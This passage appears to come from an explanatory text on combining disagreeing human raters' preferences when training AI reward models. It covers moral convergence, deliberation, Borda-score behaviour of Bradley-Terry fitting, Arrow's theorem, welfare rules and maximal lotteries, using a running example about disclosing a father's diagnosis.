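Correlations among human raters could be higher or lower than these. The formula still gives a developer a reason to recruit people through different channels and in different languages before hiring more raters from the same pool. The formula needs a different interpretation in a dispute over values, because raters who answer alike may share a framework rather than a mistake. A developer may then learn little more about the wider population from a thousand raters in one pool than from a few dozen.

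### Whether ideal reflection would lead to one view

Raters have limited time and information, so their disagreement does not show that they would still disagree after perfect reflection. Several theories define what is right by what people would conclude without those limits. In ideal-observer theories, such as the philosopher Roderick Firth's from 1952, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial person would approve of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up farther together.

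Raters might converge because reflection would have a lot to correct. Some prefer F only because they fear that the news would kill the father, and others have never considered how the case looks to someone from a different kind of family. Large groups have also changed their minds, as American doctors did about disclosing cancer diagnoses between 1961 and 1979. The surveys do not show how much of that change came from reflection rather than other causes, such as better treatments.

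Neither theory guarantees convergence, though. Two equally informed and impartial observers could still differ in how they weigh the father's calm against his having a say, unless the definition of impartiality already fixes the weights. Yudkowsky's proposal needs only partial convergence, because the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agree. The AI might therefore have no instruction about the father's diagnosis. The proposal also imagines that people had grown up together, which would probably make them agree more, but someone would have to decide what kind of society they grew up in.

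In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share background beliefs and ways of resolving differences. In a deep disagreement, they disagree about that background, so both sides may be unbiased, consistent and well informed and still have no common ground from which to argue. One of his examples was the dispute over abortion, where agreeing on the biology does not resolve the disagreement about the moral status of the foetus.

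Fogelin's argument is strongest when two sides share very little, but the five raters share a good deal. They all think it is better to ask the father than to tell him everything at once, and they can argue from there. We therefore have to find out case by case whether a disagreement is deep in Fogelin's sense. A failed argument is weak evidence that it is deep, because the next argument might succeed.

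Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply similar doubts to AI in *Societal and technological progress*. They argue that much alignment work rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the premise that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with a different one and still have a consistent geometry. They think an approach to AI safety can likewise do without assuming convergence.

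One of their reasons is that people in different societies accept different kinds of justification. Some rely on repeatable tests, others on sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or the consensus of a community. If so, there may be no neutral procedure for ideal reasoning. This argument fits the result on uncertain signals, since raters who disagree about what counts as evidence also disagree about what an observation means.

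Another reason is how people learn morality. Children learn both rules that nearly every society shares and rules specific to their own society, and they may be punished in the same way for breaking either kind. As adults, they therefore cannot easily tell by reflection which kind a rule is. One rater might sincerely believe that "never lie to a patient" is a universal rule, while another believes the same of "never burden a sick parent", and reflection would not correct either of them.

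Leibo and colleagues also point out that serious disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. This is good evidence about ordinary conditions but weaker evidence about ideal ones, which nobody has observed. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that people have never known enough or thought for long enough. The paper also makes the more radical claim that even what people call facts depends on local norms of evidence. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's own distinction between disagreements that better information might resolve and those that come from incompatible values.

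A developer can decide what to do without settling this dispute. If raters would converge only after unlimited reflection, they will still be divided when the model is released. Leibo and colleagues conclude that developers should treat lasting disagreement as normal and, among other things, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use. Someone who believes in eventual convergence could accept much of this for now. They would object if it made today's divisions permanent, for example by giving each group a model that never exposed its members to other groups' reasons.

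### What discussion changes

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, a well-known test of how discussion affects people's views. Organisers survey a random sample of the public on an issue and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then talk in small groups with moderators, question experts, and answer the survey again.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) used data from such polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They distinguished agreement on the answer from agreement on what the question is about. People agree on what the question is about when they place the options along the same line, even if they prefer different points on it.

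The answers to the daughter can be placed on a line from most to least control by the family, in the order F, S, T (tell him everything now). A ranking is *single-peaked* on this line if, on each side of the rater's favourite, answers further from it rank lower. Three of the five raters rank the answers F, S, T, so their favourite is at one end and they like each answer less as they move along the line. The other two rank them S, T, F, so their favourite is in the middle and they like the answers on both sides less. All five rankings are single-peaked, so the raters may well agree that the question is how much control the family should have, though they differ over the amount.

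A rater who ranks T, F, S does not fit, because the middle answer comes last. This rater might think that a family should either tell a dying man or not, but should never make him choose. Such rankings can leave a group without a stable majority. Suppose the first of three raters ranks F, S, T; the second ranks S, T, F; and the third ranks T, F, S. Two of the three prefer F to S, two prefer S to T, and two prefer T to F, so every answer loses to another. After discussion, the third rater might come to see S as a step towards honesty and rank T, S, F instead. S would then beat each of the others by two votes to one, although all three raters would have kept their first choices.

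List and colleagues found that participants' rankings were closer to being single-peaked after deliberation than before. Discussion had helped people see the question in the same terms, but it had not generally increased agreement on the answer. The shift toward single-peaked rankings was greater on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

These results come from public policy questions, and raters comparing model answers might behave differently. The smaller effect on prominent issues is especially concerning because people may already have firm ways of describing questions about family, religion or death. Comparing rankings before and after an event also can't separate the effect of talking from that of reading the briefing materials.

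Discussion can cause a problem if the developer also wants to treat the panel as a jury. Raters who have talked share evidence and arguments, so one persuasive but mistaken participant can lead many of them into the same error. The developer can reduce this problem by collecting each rater's judgment privately before and after the discussion. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help to show whether they changed their minds or only went along with the group.

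## What a single reward model converges to when raters do not agree

The developer eventually fits a reward model to the raters' comparisons, whether or not the raters have discussed the daughter's case. The model gives definite scores even if none of them has changed their mind. Its estimate converges when more data stop changing it, which can happen without the raters converging on a shared view.

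If 60 percent of a large population prefer F (follow the family's wish) to S (ask the father first), then with 100 ratings comparing only these two, the reward model's estimate of F's lead is 0.41, give or take 0.40. With 10,000 ratings, the margin of error shrinks to 0.04, but 40 percent of people still prefer S.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that with three or more answers, the scores rank each answer by its Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. The result applies to data with *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's framework is hidden context. So are the instructions the rater followed, which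 matter in an Anthropic dataset that mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem describes an ideal case. For one prompt, the developer has the exact share of raters $P(y\succ z)$ who prefer $y$ to $z$, for every pair of candidate answers, and the reward model can give each answer any score at all. Both candidates in a comparison come from the same distribution $D$. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley-Terry formula, fitting minimises

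$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\,\ln\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\right]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of answer $y$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\right]$$

so the fitted scores $r^*$ must satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\right]$$

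The right-hand side equals $f(r^*(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t-r^*(z))]$ is strictly increasing and is the same function for every answer. One answer therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

The loss sometimes has no minimum because the scores can grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit without changing the ranking by Borda score.

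*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) points out that the equation makes the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, apart from the effect of the penalty, but does not require them to reproduce the result of any particular pair.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, but they assumed that one set of true scores had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training objective applies Borda's rule even when its designers mean to take no position on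 how to combine people's values.

### How S wins although most raters prefer F

Three of the five raters rank the answers F, S, T, where T is telling the father everything now. The other two rank them S, T, F. Each cell below gives the number of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | F | S | T | Total | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| S | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
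| T | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.2 |

S comes first, although F beats it by three votes to two and three of the five raters like F best. Solving the equation gives S a lead of 0.31 over F, and F a lead of 1.24 over T. These scores describe the individual pairs rather badly:

| Preference | Share of raters | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| S over F | 40% | 58% |
| F over T | 60% | 78% |
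| S over T | 100% | 82% |

The model still gets the average win rates right. S actually wins 40 percent of the time in one contest and 100 percent in the other, while the model predicts 58 and 82 percent, and both pairs average 70 percent.

If the developer had never included T, which nobody ranks first, only the three-to-two vote would remain, and F would lead S by 0.41. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that every non-dictatorial ranking rule that respects unanimity, including Borda's, must sometimes let a third option affect how it ranks the other two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of answers, to argue for maximal lotteries, a randomised voting rule, instead.

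A defender of Borda's rule can reply that T is relevant, because its place in the rankings shows that two raters consider F worse than even the blunt answer, while nobody puts S last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptance over depth of support, because the rule tends to pick compromises and mark down answers that divide people. This is a respectable aim for a single model that has to serve everyone, but the rule does not always achieve it. If a share $q$ of raters rank F, S, T and the rest rank S, T, F, then S wins only while $q$ is below two thirds. Above that, F wins however strongly the others object to it.

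The defence works only if raters who rank an answer in the middle find it acceptable, and a ranking doesn't show whether they do. The three raters who put S second might find it tolerable, or they might think it nearly as cruel as T. An older criticism, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The evidence about breadth also depends on which alternatives the developer supplies. Suppose the developer adds an answer L, which advises the daughter to tell her father that he has something harmless. The first three raters rank F, L, S, T and the other two rank S, T, F, L. F now collects 11 wins, S 9, L 6 and T 4, so F is first again. Adding L makes F look like the compromise, just as adding T did for S. The survey behind the Community Alignment dataset found that language models rarely produce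 answers on the traditional side by default. If the candidates include many answers like T and few like L, the fitted scores will tend to favour S because of the mix of candidates rather than the raters' preferences.

Comparisons also don't show how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a subsidy for poorer students. Training on all users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the rest a great deal. Fitting the reward model differently would not fully solve this. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two raters, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the raters' average reward.

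Finally, raters can gain by misreporting. If two of the three who favour F claim to prefer T to S, the totals become F 6, S 5 and T 4, and F, their first choice, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive in general. A rater who sees isolated pairs and does not know how others vote could hardly exploit it, but an organised group might.

### When an answer appears several times

When all the candidates come from one model, the same advice often appears in several wordings. Suppose the candidates are F, T and four paraphrases of S, and raters choose at random between paraphrases. F beats T and each paraphrase by three votes to two, for a Borda score of 0.60. Each paraphrase loses to F, beats T unanimously and draws with the other three, for a score of 0.58. F now ranks first, even though no rater's preferences changed, because the developer sampled S more often.

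Procaccia and colleagues call near-copies of this kind *approximate clones*. They require that adding one barely change any fitted score, and they prove that the standard method does not meet this requirement. Their fix weights each answer by its uniqueness, measured as the share of the embedding space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. They then multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both answers.

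In their illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer appears very close to the third, the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth share the remaining 0.42. The scores now follow a weighted win rate, in which a group of paraphrases together counts for about as much as a single answer. If the four versions of S together get the weight that S had alone, S returns to first place.

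They also tried the method on the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance in the original dataset, and to descriptions about art once the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method's scores hardly changed. The test shows that the failure can occur in a neural network trained on text, but it doesn't show how often. The raters were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary answers to such a prompt might not divide so sharply into topics.

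Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen way of measuring distance between texts, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same. This choice is substantial when raters have different frameworks. The method assumes that every rater values neighbouring answers about equally. "Keep the diagnosis from him" and "spare him the diagnosis" may be very close by the chosen measure, but a rater who sees one as deceit and the other as kindness does not value them equally.

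### When the model overrules a unanimous preference

All five raters prefer S to T, and the fitted model also ranks S higher. This always happens when the model can set each answer's score independently, because any rater who prefers T to a third answer also prefers S to that answer, which gives S the higher Borda score. Real reward models can't set each score independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, so a change that corrects one pair shifts the scores of many others.

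Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can reverse a unanimous preference. They consider linear reward models, in which a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Their counterexample has six answers with two features each. To make it concrete, let the features be deference to the family and warmth:

| Answer | Deference | Warmth |
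|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Each answer also has a near-copy with very slightly less deference. The copy of C also gains half as much warmth as it loses in deference. Suppose 60 percent of raters value a unit of deference at 1 and a unit of warmth at 4, while the other 40 percent value deference at −1 and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers the copy of C to C, the majority because the added warmth outweighs the lost deference, and the minority because they prefer less deference.

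The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for deference and almost zero for warmth, so the model scores C above its copy. Most of the loss comes from comparisons between the A, B and C groups, where the features differ by whole units, and these weights fit those comparisons best. Weights that ranked C and its copy correctly would fit some of those comparisons better but the whole set worse.

Using a different loss function doesn't help, because the theorem covers every convex loss in common use. According to Halpern and colleagues, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer reward models. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Exact unanimity is rare in any large group of raters, and the pair in the example differs only slightly. Still, even with every rater's complete ranking, the reward model fails a test that every standard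 voting rule passes.

### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and fit the reward model to the results, discarding the split as noise. Every share $P(y\succ z)$ then becomes 1 or 0, and an answer's Borda score becomes the fraction of its contests that it wins. Ranking answers by this fraction is the rule Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. F wins both of its contests, S wins one and T wins none, so F ranks first. Pooling the same five people's individual ratings instead puts S first.

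A developer who thinks an answer should win if most people prefer it to each alternative will like this result, and leaving out T no longer changes it. But F's three-to-two win over S now counts as much as S's five-to-zero win over T. With the usual penalty on large scores, the fitted gap between F and S equals the gap between S and T. Majority labels also do not restore unanimity in linear reward models, since Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each contest can violate it.

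Majority preferences among three answers can also form a cycle, so that each answer wins one contest and the rule has no single winner. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that such ties are common, and likens reward-model training in general to Copeland's rule. That comparison fits majority labels, but the theorem gives Borda's rule for pooled individual ratings.

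Many datasets have only one rating per pair, which blurs the distinction. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison. With one label per pair, every recorded share is again 1 or 0, so the fit depends on how many contests each option wins. But one person's choice is an unreliable guide to the majority's. If a randomly chosen member of the five judges each pair, S wins both its contests 40 percent of the time, F wins both its contests 36 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle 24 percent of the time. A model that learns from thousands of similar prompts would probably average over this random variation, bringing its scores back towards Borda's rule.

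*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies how majority labels affect a trained classifier. It uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts that three raters each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In 43 percent of the contested posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

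The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the proportion of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged those outputs to get a prediction.

| Training | Accuracy, raters agreed | Accuracy, raters disagreed | Confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive posts |
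|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Separate outputs | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority voting hides contested judgments and that later changes to training cannot recover them. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because they compare each prediction with a single label per post. A prediction that matched a reasonable minority view would count as wrong, and some drop in accuracy is inevitable on posts where the vote was close. Keeping the proportions of raters' votes also made no significant difference to accuracy. The confidence result is stronger evidence, because the model trained on majority labels was the most confident on the posts that had divided the raters. Part of the contrast with the third model may reflect averaging, since the mean of 106 differing predictions is seldom extreme.

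The raters also highlighted the words that led to their choice, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. In 58 percent of pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of the highlighted words were the same, and some pairs had highlighted identical words. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, and the overlap fits the idea that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether those lines follow culture or individual habit. They also did not train any reward models, and they present the extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback as a hypothesis.

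### How training enlarges a small lead

The reward model's scores are only an intermediate step. Because the best policy, $\pi^*$, weights the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, the odds between S and F are

$$\frac{\pi^*(S)}{\pi^*(F)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(S)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(F)}\;e^{\beta\,(r(S)-r(F))}$$

The gap in scores is in the exponent, so its effect grows very quickly with $\beta$, the strength of optimisation. The lead of 0.31 that S has over F multiplies its odds by 1.4 when $\beta$ is 1, by 4.6 when it is 5 and by 21 when it is 10. Starting from a base model that gives every candidate equally often, training produces these policies:

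| $\beta$ | T among the candidates | T left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S 51%, F 38%, T 11% | F 60%, S 40% |
| 5 | S 82%, F 18% | F 88%, S 12% |
| 10 | S 95%, F 5% | F 98%, S 2% |

At the strongest setting, the daughter almost certainly hears "ask your father first" if the developer included T when collecting feedback, and "follow your family's wish" if not. The raters split three to two between F and S in both cases. The four paraphrases of S give F a lead of only about 0.08 points, but when $\beta$ is 10, that lead doubles F's odds against each paraphrase.

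The result also depends on the base model. The higher an answer's Borda score, the more training raises its probability relative to the base model, but an answer that starts rare can stay rare. If the base model gives F ten times as often as S, F is still about twice as likely at $\beta=5$, but S is about twice as likely at $\beta=10$. A developer could therefore change the model's usual answer by adjusting $\beta$, which most people would regard as a technical setting. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to the intermediate settings for a related reason. These settings place the model somewhere between certainty about the top-scoring answer and the habits of a pretrained model, which come from predicting text and not from anyone's judgment of what is right.

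Weaker optimisation keeps more variety in the answers, but it can't correct their ranking. With T among the candidates and a base model that gives them all equal probability, S remains more likely than F at every positive value of $\beta$, even though most raters prefer F.

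## Choosing an aggregation rule for one shared model

Standard training applies something close to Borda's rule by default, but a developer can also choose a rule deliberately. If every user has to get the same model, the daughter's advice can't depend on whether she shares her family's view. The choice of rule then depends on the developer's goals and on how much anyone can know about the strength of people's preferences.

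### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list what he required of it:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive. If it puts F (follow the family's wish) above S (ask the father first) and S above T (tell him everything now), it also puts F above T.
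- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions: one person's preferences always prevail, whatever anyone else thinks.

Much of this also applies to reward learning. The scores for the answers to a prompt always form a complete and transitive ranking, and developers can't rule out any combination of rankings in advance. Borda's rule violates independence, since adding T put S ahead of F. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that independence has to be relaxed, which leaves many rules to choose from.

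The choice of rule can change which option wins, as in an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. Borda's rule puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, puts B first.

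The theorem matters less when one of its assumptions fails. If all rankings are single-peaked along the same line, a majority vote on each pair gives a transitive ranking (ties aside) and meets the other conditions. The five raters' two rankings of F, S and T are single-peaked in this way. Arrow also allowed only rankings as input. A rule that averages how strongly people value each answer can compare F with S without using their views on T. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring strength doesn't help unless the strengths are comparable between people. Arrow also required a ranking as output, but a language model needs only a probability for each answer.

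### Four rules and one question

Suppose 60 percent of users belong to a family group and 40 percent to an autonomy group. They rank the answers as the five raters did, but now the strength of their preferences is known:

| | Family group (60%) | Autonomy group (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.3 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0.8 |

One way to obtain such numbers is to offer people gambles. A value of 0.3 for S means that the family group is indifferent between S for certain and a 30 percent chance of F with T otherwise. Write $u_g(y)$ for the value of answer $y$ to group $g$, and $w_g$ for the group's share of users. Four rules then give the following results:

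- **Average welfare** is $\sum_g w_g u_g(y)$. F scores 0.68, S 0.58 and T 0.32, so F wins.
- **Maxmin**, the worst-off-group rule, picks the answer with the highest $\min_g u_g(y)$. F scores 0.2, S 0.3 and T 0, so S wins.
- **The Nash product** is $\prod_g u_g(y)$, which multiplies the groups' values without regard to their size. F scores 0.2, S 0.3 and T 0, so S wins.
- **A maximal lottery** is a set of probabilities for the answers that no other set of probabilities beats in a pairwise vote. F beats both S and T by 60 percent to 40, so the lottery always gives F.

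The main attraction of the average is that it counts every user's gain equally, but this allows a large group's gain to outweigh a small group's serious loss. Maxmin protects the small group but can be wasteful. If the developer found an answer worth 0.31 to both groups, maxmin would choose it over S, although the family group would gain only 0.01 and the autonomy group would lose 0.69. The Nash product is less extreme than maxmin. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers have the same average, but the first has a higher Nash product because its utilities are even.

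Maxmin can do better if the model can randomise. Suppose the model gives F with probability $p$ and S otherwise. The family group then expects $0.3+0.7p$ and the autonomy group $1-0.8p$. These are equal at $p=7/15$, where each group expects about 0.63. Compared with always giving S, this more than doubles the worst-off group's expected value from 0.3 and raises the average across all users from 0.58 to 0.63, still below the 0.68 from always giving F. The Nash product is also highest with a mixture, one that gives F about 41 percent of the time.

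Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any one answer leaves out some relevant considerations. But 0.63 is an average over many conversations, and each daughter gets only one piece of advice. Two daughters in the same situation could get opposite advice for no reason anyone could explain to them. Randomising is easier to defend for questions a person asks often than for a decision a family makes once.

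### The missing common unit

If the numbers for the autonomy group were twice as large, none of its members would choose differently. They would rank the answers the same way and accept the same gambles. The same is true if each of their numbers rose by 0.2. But these changes alter the results of three of the four rules:

| Rule | Original numbers | Autonomy group's numbers doubled | Autonomy group's numbers raised by 0.2 |
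|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | F | S | F |
| Maxmin | S | F | F |
| Nash product | S | S | F |
| Maximal lottery | F | F | F |

Doubling the autonomy group's values shifts the average in that group's favor and maxmin in the family group's favor. S now averages 0.98 and F only 0.76. The autonomy group's value for F has risen to 0.4, above the family group's 0.3 for S, so maxmin now protects the family group instead. The Nash product doubles for every answer, so its ranking stays the same. However, that ranking depends on where zero is set. Economists who use the product for bargaining usually set zero at what each side would get without an agreement, which is hard to determine for a question about a dying father.

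The average therefore needs a common unit for the two groups, maxmin needs a common unit and a common zero, and the Nash product needs a meaningful zero for each group. The groups' frameworks provide none of these. The autonomy group can compare how much worse F is than S with how much worse T is than S, but neither framework gives a rate for converting family duty into the father's say. An outsider who proposed one would have to rely on their own view of how much each consideration matters.

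Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should act. A lie might be a grave wrong under one theory, while only its effects on welfare matter under another, and neither theory provides a way to compare the two assessments. Some philosophers propose giving each theory the same range of values. Others, including William MacAskill, have suggested treating theories as voters and using Borda's rule when only their rankings of the options are available.

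If the developer sets each group's best answer to 1 and its worst to 0, the result depends on which answers are included. With F, S and T, the family group's numbers stay as they are, and the autonomy group's become 1 for S, 0.75 for T and 0 for F. F then averages 0.60 and S 0.58. Now suppose the developer adds an answer that nobody would choose, which the family group would have put at −1 and which falls within the autonomy group's existing range. Rescaling halves the family group's gap between F and S, and S wins easily.

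### Comparing answers without a common unit

Two options can be comparable even when the values they serve have no common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that every comparison needs a *covering consideration*, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment is still comparable to a parking officer's mercy in not writing a ticket, because the policy does more for the state's political legitimacy.

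On this view, developers should ask raters which answer is better in one stated respect, such as the good of everyone involved. Each rater then weighs respect for the family against respect for the patient, instead of the developer scoring the two separately and adding the scores. One advantage is that a rater can give the family's wish more weight when the father is confused and less when he is lucid. Fixed weights would miss this difference unless the developer had foreseen it.

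The approach works less well when raters reject the covering consideration. If the question is which answer is better for the father, a rater who thinks the decision belongs to the family may consider this the wrong question. They can still answer it, but the dataset will record their judgment about what is better for the father, not their view of what the daughter should do. Everyone may accept a vaguer question, such as which answer is better overall, because each rater can interpret it through their own framework. Even if every rater produces a complete ranking this way, the developer still has to combine the rankings.

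Chang also thinks two options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Reward scores can represent this only as a tie, and the smallest improvement to one answer breaks a tie. Developers could test for parity by making F slightly gentler. A rater who thought F and S were exactly equal should now choose F, but one who thought they were on a par may still be unable to choose.

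### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery avoids the missing unit by using only pairwise votes. Formally, it is a distribution $p^*$ over answers such that, for every other distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*,\;z\sim q}\left[P(y\succ z)\right]\ge\tfrac12$$

An answer drawn from $p^*$ wins, on average, at least half of the votes against an answer drawn from any other distribution. Such a distribution always exists. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always selects it. Otherwise, the lottery spreads its probability over several answers.

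Among the 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery gives B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets the most because C beats A by the widest margin. The lottery's expected margin against each of the three options is zero.

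In the daughter's case, the lottery gives F whether or not T is among the candidates, unlike the pooled reward model. Adding exact copies of S would not help S either. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change a maximal lottery, however slightly they differ.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for language models. They cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that this is the only rule to meet versions of Arrow's main conditions when the outcome is a lottery. The theorem avoids Arrow's conclusion by dropping the requirement that the collective preference be transitive and by limiting how people may compare lotteries.

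To train a language model this way, developers use *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced. They fit a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, without reducing each answer to a score. They then train the policy in a two-player game in which a player wins by producing the preferred answer. In practice the opponents are versions of the policy itself. With enough capacity and no penalty for leaving the base model, the game's equilibrium is the maximal lottery. (The equilibrium and the Nash product are both named after the mathematician John Nash, but they are different ideas.)

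Ignoring how strongly people feel also has a drawback. The lottery picks F every time if 60 percent of people prefer it, and would do the same at 51 percent, even if the majority barely cared and the minority were appalled. It randomises only when no single answer wins, so it doesn't give each view a share of the answers in proportion to its support.

### How much average welfare a rule can lose

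In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons alone. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

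They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with a Bradley-Terry probability of their own. A number $\eta$, the same for everyone, measures how consistently users choose what they value more. With unlimited data and no penalty for leaving the base model, the distortion of maximal lotteries is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

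No method can guarantee lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Borda's rule is at most the square of this expression. They also prove that for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the figure for maximal lotteries.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Borda's rule, at most |
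|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent users make the guarantee worse because their votes carry less information about how strong their preferences are. When users waver more over small differences than over large ones, the vote shares partly reflect that strength, but if everyone always picks the answer they value more, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

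A version of their main example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that $\eta$ is 5 and that a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only 62 percent of the time, so the special answer gets almost half of the votes against any other answer. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. But all the contests look like ties, so no method can identify the special answer from the votes. If there are many answers, a guess will usually miss it and pick one with an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

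The proof for maximal lotteries is short. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is $L=1/4$, and its average slope between a utility difference of 0 and one of 1 is $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$, with $\sigma$ for the curve and both slopes measured per unit of $\eta$. Straight lines with these slopes bound the curve, so that for any two policies $p$ and $q$ with average utilities $U(p)$ and $U(q)$,

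$$P(p\succ q)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\left(L\,U(p)-\ell\,U(q)\right)$$

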